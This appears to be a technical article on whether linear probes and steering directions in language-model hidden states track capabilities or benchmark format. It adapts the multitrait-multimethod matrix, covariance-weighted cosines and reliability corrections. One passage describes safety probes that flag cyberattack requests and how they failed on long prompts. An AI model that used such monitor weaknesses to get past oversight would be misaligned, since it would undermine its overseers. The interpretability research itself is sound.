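# Separating capability from benchmark style in the internal representations of language models

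## How a benchmark can pass for a capability inside a model

Researchers usually measure what a language model can do by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, and look for signs of a capability such as arithmetic or logical inference.

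To find such a trace, researchers need examples of the capability at work, and they usually take them from a benchmark. What they find may then reflect the capability or the way that benchmark asks its questions. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality and ability tests, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods to see which measurements agree. No published study seems to have applied that full design to a language model's internal representations. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of it, and many of them concern correct answers or true statements rather than capabilities themselves.

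### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, has 40 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Researchers often look at the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because it can draw on the whole question and the model has not yet written any of its answer.

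A direction is a fixed vector *w* in the same space as the hidden states. Projecting a hidden state *h* onto it gives a score, *w·h* / ‖*w*‖, which is high when *h* lies far along *w*. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of one group of prompts from that of another. Another way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from *w·h* + *b*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the labelled examples.

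Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", which helps when scores shift up or down from one dataset to the next.

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for mathematical reasoning. She takes 500 maths questions from one benchmark and 500 logic questions from another, trains a probe on half of each, and tests it on the rest. The AUROC is 1. But all the maths questions ask for a free answer, and all the logic questions are multiple choice. The probe may have picked up mathematics or just the absence of a list of options. She can't tell which from the held-out questions, because they pair subject and format in the same way. She needs maths questions with options and logic questions without them. In *Linear Probes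 Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) also got perfect accuracy from a probe for "reasoning type" when each type came from its own benchmark.

### What a test measures, and how

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend it to measure. Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so testers have to justify inferring it from scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the central task as connecting a latent construct, such as reasoning capability, with a concrete measurement. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) writes that machine-learning researchers often skip that step and report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

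*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short free-form answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. In older psychological terms, the phenomenon is the trait, while the task and metric are part of the method.

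The researcher's maths probe shows why the two can be impossible to tell apart. Let *t* be +1 for a maths question and −1 for a logic question, and let *m* be +1 for a free answer and −1 for multiple choice. Write the score of a question on her direction as

*s* = *a·t* + *b·m* + *e*,

where *a* is the pull of the subject, *b* is the pull of the format and *e* is everything else. If subject and format vary independently and all four combinations are equally common, and if *e* is unrelated to both, the variance of the score is *a*² + *b*² + Var(*e*). The first term is trait variance, the part due to what the test is meant to measure. The second is method variance, the part due to the way of measuring.

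In her data, though, *t* and *m* are always equal, so the score reduces to (*a* + *b*)*·t* + *e*. A direction with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 fits exactly as well as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, and more questions of the same sort will not distinguish them. If she swaps the formats, the score becomes (*a* − *b*)*·t* + *e*. The AUROC then stays above 0.5 if the subject affects the score more than the format does, but drops below 0.5 if the format has the larger effect, because the probe then ranks logic questions above maths questions.

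Real benchmarks differ in much more than the presence of answer options, including the source and purpose of their text. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Answer formats range from one letter to free prose to structured output such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. Instructions also vary, and complicated ones lower the scores of weaker models more than those of strong ones.

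Scoring rules can also affect what a probe learns. Under exact matching, a right answer in the wrong layout can count as an error, so any probe trained to predict errors will learn partly about layout. Differences in difficulty are easy to overlook, but if the maths set is harder than the logic set, a probe can separate the two by difficulty alone. Some questions may also have been in the model's training data. Models do markedly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

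### How benchmark makers define capabilities

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, using the same questionnaire for each paper. They found that 78.2% of the papers define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. So only about four in ten benchmarks have a definition that is both stated and widely accepted.

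Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) treat their target as a composite of several abilities, which may matter more to anyone looking for directions in a model's representations. GSM8K's creators, for example, attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, so a probe trained on it could detect either ability.

The benchmarks vary less in method than their number suggests. Exact matching is used to score 81.3% of them and is the only metric for 40.7%, while 42.6% contain data reused from existing benchmarks. Two benchmarks with different names can therefore share questions or a scoring rule, and a direction in a model's representations that carries over from one to the other may reflect that overlap rather than a shared capability.

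Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer any evidence that the benchmark measures its target, 35.2% compare it with other benchmarks for similar phenomena, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because agreement between two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, enough papers lack these checks that a researcher cannot rely on a benchmark's name to know what its questions have in common.

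### Three things that go by the name of capability direction

Papers apply the idea of a capability direction to at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Kind of direction | What the researcher contrasts | Claim it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement direction | Prompts that call for a capability and prompts that do not | The hidden state registers what the prompt calls for | Whether the model has the capability |
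| Correctness direction | Questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong | The hidden state predicts success | Whether success comes from the capability or from easy questions |
| Performance direction | Answers with and without the direction added to the hidden state | Moving the hidden state this way changes how well the model does | Whether the change runs through the capability or through, say, the length of the answer |

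Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, looked for requirement directions. They sorted user requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no properties: whether an assistant would have to fetch outside information, process it, or change something in the world. Across four open models, linear probes on the last token of the prompt got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests.

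The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live lookup, but the request already contains the answer. The probes beat the best text-only classifier on these requests by 20 to 24 percentage points, which is evidence that they were not simply matching keywords. However, the models did much worse when the researchers asked them to name the classes in words, and the experiment did not test whether they could carry out the requests.

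In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a correctness direction by subtraction. They took the average hidden state for trivia questions that a model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. Across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but its predictions were close to chance on GSM8K's math problems. The researchers suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have distinct directions.

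That is possible, but the same trivia direction beat the best alternative predictor by 28 to 39 AUROC points on bare sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". GSM8K differs from trivia not only in subject but also in length, storytelling and the number of steps to a solution. Any of these differences could have caused the transfer to fail. Length is also a possible confound in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), where the number of tokens in a programming task predicted better than chance whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests.

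Performance directions come from steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, built such directions from 160 problems in MATH500, a benchmark of harder mathematics, and tested them on 280 others. The best method for each of three models gained between 0.71 and 3.22 percentage points, or two to nine extra correct answers. Results on two mathematics competitions were uneven. On Llama 3.1 8B, two methods that helped on MATH500 helped on one competition and hurt on the other.

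The way the directions were built also leaves room for doubt. Cai and colleagues contrasted correct solutions by GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, with the smaller model's own attempts, so the two sets differ in which model wrote them as well as in quality.

Much larger gains are possible, but they don't necessarily indicate a general capability. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let a model reason step by step, then copied hidden states from that reasoning, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for only the answer. They recorded which copies produced the correct answer, and used the successful and failed copies to build a separate direction for each question. Turning the hidden state towards that direction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average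 direction within each task for all its questions, accuracy stayed at 46%. The procedure requires knowing the correct answers, and the directions it finds seem mostly specific to individual questions.

All three kinds also share an older weakness of probing, which is that its results are correlational. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this among the standing criticisms of the method. A probe can find information in a hidden state that the later layers never use. Steering does test for an effect on behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one task or set of texts may not work on another, and that a successful intervention may act through an unintended route.

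### Where the mistake would cost something

Companies already use probes on inputs that differ from the probes' training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes need little extra compute, since the model computes its hidden states anyway, and the findings informed the monitoring of Google's public chatbot. But existing probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and the team needed both new probe designs and more varied training data to cover a broad range of prompts. The probes were meant to detect misuse rather than a capability, but the obstacle was prompt length, which had nothing to do with harm.

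Steering relies on the same assumption, since a "mathematics" direction is of little use if it helps only with problems laid out like those in MATH500. The assumption matters more when an evaluator wants to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous skill. Barez and colleagues count this among the tasks that most require examining a model's internals, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An evaluator might take a direction for the skill from a multiple-choice benchmark and then monitor it while the model works through a long, open-ended task. If the direction tracks the answer format, the score will stay low whatever the model can do.

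## The multitrait-multimethod matrix, rebuilt for hidden states

Adding a second benchmark for the same skill may not separate skill from format, because agreement between the two benchmarks' directions may reflect the shared skill or a shared format. Without a different skill for comparison, a researcher can't tell how much agreement the format produces on its own.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) concluded that testers need at least two traits and at least two methods, and should measure every trait by every method. They treated each test as a "trait-method unit" and put the correlations among the units into one table.

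### Four kinds of entry, four requirements

An example matrix might cover three capabilities: arithmetic (A), logical inference (L) and factual recall (F). Each is tested in three formats: multiple choice (1), free answer (2) and yes/no verification (3), where the model judges whether a proposed answer is right. The nine tests have 36 correlations between them. Nine of these, which Campbell and Fiske call validity values, are between tests of the same capability in different formats. Another nine are between tests of different capabilities in the same format, and the remaining 18 are between tests that share neither. The diagonal holds each test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of itself.

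The numbers below are invented to show a matrix that passes. Bold marks the same capability in different formats, and parentheses mark reliabilities.

| | A1 | L1 | F1 | A2 | L2 | F2 | A3 | L3 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.86) | | | | | | | | |
| L1 | .45 | (.83) | | | | | | | |
| F1 | .27 | .33 | (.88) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **.62** | .31 | .12 | (.84) | | | | | |
| L2 | .29 | **.59** | .19 | .43 | (.80) | | | | |
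| F2 | .13 | .17 | **.63** | .25 | .32 | (.87) | | | |
| A3 | **.60** | .30 | .11 | **.59** | .29 | .11 | (.78) | | |
| L3 | .31 | **.58** | .18 | .28 | **.57** | .18 | .47 | (.75) | |
| F3 | .12 | .19 | **.61** | .13 | .19 | **.61** | .29 | .34 | (.82) |

The averages are 0.60 for the same capability, 0.35 for the same format and 0.20 for neither.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. First, the validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Meeting this requirement is evidence of convergent validity. Second, each validity value should exceed the values in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. Free-answer arithmetic (A2) correlates at 0.62 with multiple-choice arithmetic and at no more than 0.31 with any test of another capability in another format.

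The next requirement, which is harder to meet, is that a test should correlate more highly with other tests of its own trait than with tests of other traits that use the same method. A2 correlates at 0.62 and 0.59 with the other tests of its trait, and at 0.43 and 0.25 with the tests of other traits that share its method. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. In this table, arithmetic and logic are always the closest pair, followed by logic and recall, then arithmetic and recall. These last three requirements concern discriminant validity.

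In the table, arithmetic and logic correlate at 0.45 when both are multiple choice and at about 0.30 when their formats differ, so sharing a format adds about 0.15 to the correlation. This rough estimate assumes the tests are about equally reliable.

Measures often fail this criterion. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up example, the tests from only one of the three methods correlate more highly by trait than by method, and only to some degree. They expected real data to look like that, but most of the published matrices they examined did worse.

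Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that the original guidelines came with no significance tests, and they replace inspection by eye with formal comparisons of average correlations. To check for a consistent pattern, they list the correlations between traits for each method and correlate the lists. For multiple choice and free answer in the table above, the lists correlate at 0.998. But with three capabilities, each list has only three numbers, so a serious check needs more capabilities.

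*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the matrix to language models, comparing two questionnaires for the same five personality traits. It counted a trait as distinct only if the trait's correlation across the questionnaires exceeded the other entries in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. Logical inference in the invented matrix would fall short of that threshold, although it meets Campbell and Fiske's requirements. Its multiple-choice and free-answer tests correlate at 0.59, while the four comparison values average 0.24, a difference of 0.35.

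Two limits of the method in psychology also apply here. First, the table can separate arithmetic only from the other capabilities it includes. A direction that passes might still represent handling numbers of any kind, including dates and prices, because no test here covers those. Second, the formats have to differ substantially. Multiple choice and yes/no verification both put a candidate answer in the prompt, so their directions could agree for that reason. If they did, the entries in that part of the table that share neither capability nor format label would also rise. Campbell and Fiske advise judging a validity value by how far it exceeds those entries.

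What counts as a method also depends on the purpose. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the correlations among six of the ten subtests in a 1936 study. These subtests covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each with social or abstract content. When they treated social intelligence as the trait, it showed no validity. When they treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, the same 15 correlations gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary. Similarly, yes/no verification is a format for someone studying arithmetic, but a capability for someone who wants to use the model as a grader.

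### What takes the place of the person

The correlations in Campbell and Fiske's examples are mostly across people. Each schoolchild has a courtesy rating from classmates and a courtesy score from a word-association test, so a researcher can correlate the two. Benchmark items don't come with paired scores like these. A GSM8K problem is a free-answer maths question, and it has no score as a multiple-choice question or as a test of factual recall.

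One option is to let models take the place of people. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the resulting model rankings. They note that existing benchmarks do not fit the full design, because nobody has varied their methods systematically and their makers often leave the target concept vague. Models from the same family resemble each other, so the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also builds its matrix across models.

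The comparisons are imprecise with so few models. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.65, which includes the passing matrix's averages for both "same capability" and "neither". With 53 models, the interval is still about 0.09 to 0.57. The bigger problem is that such a matrix describes differences between models. If every model were equally good at arithmetic, arithmetic scores would not correlate with anything, even if each model had a clear arithmetic direction.

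A researcher also cannot pool directions from many models directly, because hidden states in different models have different lengths and axes. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found directions for 1,036 concepts by contrasting stories that express a concept with stories that express its opposite. Most of the concepts concern character, safety or style of reasoning. To compare models, they computed the similarity of every pair of concepts within each model and then compared the resulting tables.

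A concept's similarities to all the other concepts had a median rank correlation of 0.987 between models. Some of the concepts closest to a capability had the lowest correlations, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868. A similar approach would be to make one multitrait-multimethod matrix per model and check whether the matrices agree.

Within a single model, the simplest table would hold cosines between pairs of directions. Computing it requires no items once the directions are known. But an ordinary cosine weights every dimension of the hidden state equally, including those in which hidden states hardly differ.

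The remaining choice is to treat each item as a person, each direction as a test, and each projection as a test score. This works because a direction can score any hidden state from its layer, whatever benchmark the item came from, so the GSM8K problem can have nine scores, one from each of nine directions.

### Building the matrix

The researcher first fits nine directions, one for each combination of capability and format, keeping the format constant within each fit. She fits a correctness direction by contrasting right and wrong answers to questions in one format, such as multiple-choice arithmetic. She fits a requirement direction by contrasting, for example, multiple-choice arithmetic questions with multiple-choice prompts that require none of the three capabilities.

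Contrasting arithmetic with logic and recall, instead of with those neutral prompts, would fix part of the result in advance. Suppose each direction is the average hidden state for one capability minus the mean of the averages for the other two. The three directions then add up to zero, and so do the three scores of every item. If the scores have equal variance, every pair correlates at exactly −0.5, so the same-format entries would be low whatever the model represents.

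Using one set of neutral prompts for all three capabilities has the opposite effect, because anything odd about those prompts enters all three directions. Using a separate neutral set for each capability avoids at least the part of this effect that is due to chance. Correctness directions avoid both problems, because each capability has its own right and wrong answers.

Next she collects a pool of items that she did not use to fit the directions, because a probe can partly memorise its training examples. The pool contains the same number of items from each of the nine combinations. She records the model's hidden state for each item at the same layer and the same kind of token position, scores every item with all nine directions, and correlates the nine columns of scores.

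The pool should also cover a wide range. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow sample of people lowers correlations, and that narrowing some traits more than others is worse because it distorts the comparisons. If the model gets nearly every recall question right but only half the logic questions, correctness on recall barely varies across the pool, and a correctness direction for recall may have low correlations for that reason alone.

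### Why the correlation is a weighted cosine

Let *h*ᵢ be the hidden state of item *i* in a pool of *n* items, and let *c*ᵢ be the same vector after subtracting the pool's average. The centred covariance matrix of the pool is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ᵢᵀ.

Call the two directions *u* and *v*. Direction *u* gives item *i* the score *u·h*ᵢ, plus a constant if it comes from a probe. Subtracting the average score removes the constant and leaves *u·c*ᵢ. The covariance of the two columns of scores is therefore

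(1/*n*) Σ (*u·c*ᵢ)(*v·c*ᵢ) = *u*ᵀ*Sv*.

By the same step, the variances are *u*ᵀ*Su* and *v*ᵀ*Sv*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives the correlation:

*r* = *u*ᵀ*Sv* / √((*u*ᵀ*Su*)(*v*ᵀ*Sv*)).

This is the covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine. It would be the ordinary cosine if *S* were the identity matrix, with the hidden states varying equally in every dimension and the dimensions uncorrelated. Correlating scores over items is therefore equivalent to comparing pairs of directions using *S*. This equivalence is exact and does not require normally distributed scores.

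A two-dimensional example shows how far the weighted and ordinary cosines can differ. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. Take *u* = (1, 5) and *v* = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (9 − 0.25)/(9 + 0.25) = 0.95, so they rank the items almost identically. The large second components hardly affect the ranking because the items barely differ in that dimension.

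Real hidden states are lopsided in the same way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated that their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. When they compared probes for true and false statements, the weighted cosine predicted transfer between datasets far better than the ordinary cosine. Their probes concern truth rather than capabilities, but the algebra is the same for any linear direction.

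*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) traces the measure to face-recognition research from 2003. The paper also notes that the measure could be confusing because the better-known Mahalanobis distance between data points uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, whereas this cosine uses the matrix itself.

Nobody has to compute *S* in practice. It would have over 26 million entries for Qwen3-14B, while correlating two columns of scores takes one line of code. The formula is still useful because it shows that the correlation between two directions depends on *S*, and therefore on the pool of items. A different mix of items can change it a great deal. Ying and Ravfogel's team took *S* from whichever dataset they were testing on, which suits predictions about that dataset. A multitrait-multimethod matrix needs one pool for all its entries,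 because otherwise a difference between two entries might come from the items.

### When differences between benchmarks take over

A pool drawn from several benchmarks contains two sorts of variation. Items differ from other items in their own benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in their averages. The covariance matrix splits accordingly:

*S* = *W* + *B*,

where *W* is the average of the covariance matrices inside each benchmark, weighted by its share of the items, and *B* is the covariance of the benchmark averages. For two equally large benchmarks whose average hidden states differ by a vector *d*, *B* is ¼*dd*ᵀ. Ying and colleagues use this identity in their theory of probe transfer, with the two classes that a probe separates in place of two benchmarks.

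A large gap between two benchmarks' average scores can make two probes correlate strongly in the pooled data, even if they correlate weakly within each benchmark. Suppose that within each benchmark the two probes' scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.20, like the pairs in the invented matrix that share neither capability nor format. If the benchmarks are pooled in equal numbers, and one benchmark averages four units higher on both probes, the gap adds (4/2)² = 4 to each variance and 4 to the covariance. The pooled correlation is then (0.20 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.84.

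The two probes now seem to measure nearly the same thing, but they share only a sensitivity to something that differs between the benchmarks, perhaps prompt length. If one probe scored the first benchmark higher and the other scored the second higher, the pooled correlation would be −0.76. A researcher who reports only the pooled correlation could therefore report strong agreement or strong opposition between probes that are weakly related within each benchmark. Replacing *S* with *W* gives the within-source correlation, 0.20 in both cases, and she should report it next to the pooled one.

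But she shouldn't report it alone. In a typical pool, every item in an arithmetic benchmark requires arithmetic, so the contrast that defines a requirement direction lies entirely between benchmarks, and *W* removes it along with the style. Only finer variation remains, such as one word problem needing more calculation than another. Correctness directions lose less, since most benchmarks contain both right and wrong answers.

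Ying and colleagues saw a related loss when they removed the difference between classes from the covariance. The R² of a linear fit between the cosine and probe performance on new data fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Their probes were meant to detect the class difference, so it makes sense that removing it weakened the fit.

A balanced pool with all nine combinations is a better compromise for requirement directions. Because every format contains equal numbers of arithmetic, logic and recall items, the researcher can subtract each format's average score without removing the differences between capabilities. This doesn't work with an ordinary collection of benchmarks, in which each capability has its own format.

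### Reliability, and what to do about it

Psychologists can estimate reliability by giving people the same test twice, because people vary from day to day. This does not work for a language model, because repeating a prompt produces essentially the same hidden state, and a fixed direction gives it the same score. The uncertainty comes from fitting the direction, since different training items would have produced a different one. The equivalent of a repeated test is to split one benchmark's items into two halves, fit a direction on each, score the shared pool with both directions and correlate the scores.

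That correlation goes on the diagonal. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, from agreement between maximally similar methods to agreement between maximally different ones. A random split of a benchmark lies at the similar end. If the benchmark reuses a few templates, both halves will contain all of them, and a direction that tracks the templates will look very reliable. High reliability shows that the direction is stable, but not what it tracks.

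A direction can also classify well without being stable. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions built from only eight stories for each side of a concept separated new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 across three models. But directions from two independent sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and directions from two halves of a set of 1,000 had a cosine of at least 0.994. These are ordinary cosines, so correlations between scores could differ, but they show how many examples a stable direction may need.

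How the direction is fitted also matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from average hidden states rather than from the weights of their probes. Training adjusts a probe's weights partly to cancel noise, so they do not in general point along the difference between the class averages. A matrix that mixed the two kinds of direction could therefore show low correlations for reasons unrelated to capability or format.

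Halving the data makes a direction look less reliable than the one fitted on all of it. The standard remedy in psychology is the Spearman–Brown formula. If two directions fitted on equally large samples correlate at *r*, then with *k* times as much data they should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When the benchmark is split in half, *k* is 2, so a correlation of 0.60 between halves implies a reliability of 1.20/1.60 = 0.75 for the full benchmark. The formula assumes that the random part of a direction shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, which is true of differences between averages. It fits Scherbakov and colleagues' results fairly well. They went from eight stories to 128, so *k* is 16, and the formula predicts that correlations of 0.39 and 0.47 will rise to 0.91 and 0.93, which match the observed values. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, a little below the observed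 value.

With the reliabilities in hand, the researcher can estimate how strongly two directions would correlate if she had unlimited data to fit them. She divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. In the invented matrix, logical inference by free answer (L2) and by yes/no verification (L3) correlate at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. The corrected value is

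0.57 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.57 / 0.775 = 0.74.

So about 0.17 of the distance from perfect agreement came from unstable directions. The rest needs another explanation, such as the difference in format.

Leaving out this step can create a spurious format effect. Multiple-choice arithmetic (A1) correlates at 0.60 with yes/no arithmetic (A3), whose reliability is 0.78. If the researcher had so few yes/no items that this reliability fell to 0.30, the correlation would drop to about 0.60 × √(0.30/0.78) = 0.37, even though the model had not changed. The correlation would then be lower than the 0.45 between A1 and multiple-choice logic (L1), so the matrix would fail the requirement that tests of the same capability correlate more strongly than tests that share only a format.

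Researchers should also judge ordinary cosines against the agreement between split halves, not against 1. A cosine of 0.43 would be a poor result for Scherbakov and colleagues' directions, which were estimated from 1,000 stories, but about as high as anyone could expect from eight stories.

The correction assumes that the random errors in the two directions are independent. Directions that share neutral prompts or other training items break that assumption, and directions within the same format usually do share them. Dividing by the reliabilities then enlarges a correlation that was already too high. With very low reliabilities, the corrected value can exceed 1, so the results should include both the corrected and uncorrected matrices. Marsh and colleagues prefer to estimate the error-free correlations in one statistical model from several separate measurements of each unit. For hidden states,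 those measurements could be directions fitted on separate parts of each benchmark.

### A geometric version for model outputs

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, also combine Campbell and Fiske's matrix with geometry, but they apply it to a model's written answers rather than its hidden states. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a point in space. They treat changes to the prompt as the methods: paraphrasing it, translating it, assigning the model a persona or extending the conversation. They describe any observed movement of the points as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error.

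The framework's three traits are stability, position (how far the answers lie from some reference point) and coverage (how wide a range they span). Nine existing or adapted measures fill the cells. For example, the Paraphrase Instability Score is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded versions of a question and the centre of those answers. The framework classifies measures but contains no table of correlations to test against Campbell and Fiske's requirements. It also does not clearly separate traits from methods, because instability under rewording appears both as a trait and as the effect of a method.

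The framework also excludes two of the capabilities in the invented matrix, arithmetic and logical inference. Sakhawat and colleagues require that a small change in the meaning of a text move its point only a little. In arithmetic, formal logic and computer code, a small edit, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, can completely change the result. They therefore declare the framework invalid for all three and limit it to topics such as political or cultural positions, where meaning shifts gradually.

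The correlation between direction scores doesn't require similar prompts to have similar hidden states. Pairs of prompts that differ by one symbol are useful in the pool because they change what the model has to work out while leaving the format, length and source of the text almost the same.

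## Which study designs can separate capability from benchmark

The matrix needs every capability in every format, but researchers who look for capabilities in hidden states usually use one benchmark per capability. Capability and benchmark then always change together, so no analysis of the data can separate their effects. Statisticians call this aliasing. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, works through an industrial experiment with three factors, each set to +1 or −1. To save runs, the engineer always sets *X*₃ to the product of *X*₁ and *X*₂. Any estimate of the effect of *X*₃ is then *c*₃ + *c*₁₂, its own effect plus the joint effect of *X*₁ and *X*₂. This is acceptable if the joint effect is small.

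We can't assume that a benchmark's style has only a small effect on hidden states. In the earlier example of maths and logic questions, the data determined only the sum of the subject and format effects. Including a few items that break the pattern makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately, but not precisely. For example, if 95% of the maths questions ask for a free answer and 95% of the logic questions are multiple choice, subject and format correlate at 0.90, and the variance of the estimated subject effect is 1/(1 − 0.90²) = 5.3 times as large as in a balanced set of the same size.

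### Three reasoning types from three benchmarks

Sahoo and colleagues, whose probe for reasoning type had perfect accuracy, deliberately used an aliased design to follow standard practice. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for each type of reasoning. LogiQA 2.0, a set of four-option logic questions about a passage, represented deduction. ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, represented induction. αNLI, in which the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, represented abduction.

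Qwen3-14B answered 86% of the 750 questions correctly. At layer 32, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the questions and tests on the rest. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because both sets of labels group the questions identically.

The researchers then tried to remove the influence of format. They used regression to predict each hidden state from its source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning is left.

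That conclusion does not follow. A regression on source predicts each hidden state to be the average for its benchmark, so subtracting the predictions leaves all three benchmarks with an average of zero. Each reasoning type has its own benchmark, so the three reasoning types also have an average of zero. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average.

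Half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. Researchers train probes with convex losses, so a probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every hidden state were replaced by its class average. If the class averages coincide, that replacement gives the probe the same input for every class, so it does no better than a constant guess. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the fit slightly, so their class averages were only nearly equal.

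A model could have one dimension that encodes reasoning type and is unaffected by format, with a value of 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Regressing out the source would subtract 1 from the LogiQA items, 2 from the ARC items and 3 from the αNLI items, leaving 0 everywhere. The probe's accuracy would fall from 100% to chance, as it did in the experiment. Accuracy would fall in the same way for a model with no representation of reasoning type, because the probe could reach 100% from differences in style alone. The design therefore cannot distinguish the two models, and the result is not evidence that reasoning types are absent from the hidden states.

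Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and response length. That would leave other differences in place, since LogiQA and ARC both have four options but differ in vocabulary and subject. When the researchers restricted the probe to those two benchmarks, its accuracy stayed near perfect, which could again be due to either style or reasoning. Difficulty also varies with the source. The model answered 73.2% of the LogiQA questions correctly, 93.6% of ARC and 91.2% of αNLI.

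One of the paper's reported accuracies also looks wrong. It reports 33.3% for a classifier that uses only the number of options, and describes this as partial separation. Two options always mean αNLI, so a classifier can get all 250 of those items right. If it labels every four-option item LogiQA, it also gets 250 of the other 500 right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. An accuracy of 33.3% is no better than chance, which suggests a mistake in the feature or the fit.

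Regression can also bias results when there is no aliasing. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* found that regressing out a confound from the whole dataset before cross-validation biases accuracy downward, sometimes to below chance. Making the regression part of each round of training removed the bias, but this doesn't fix an aliased design, because the training averages would still be equal.

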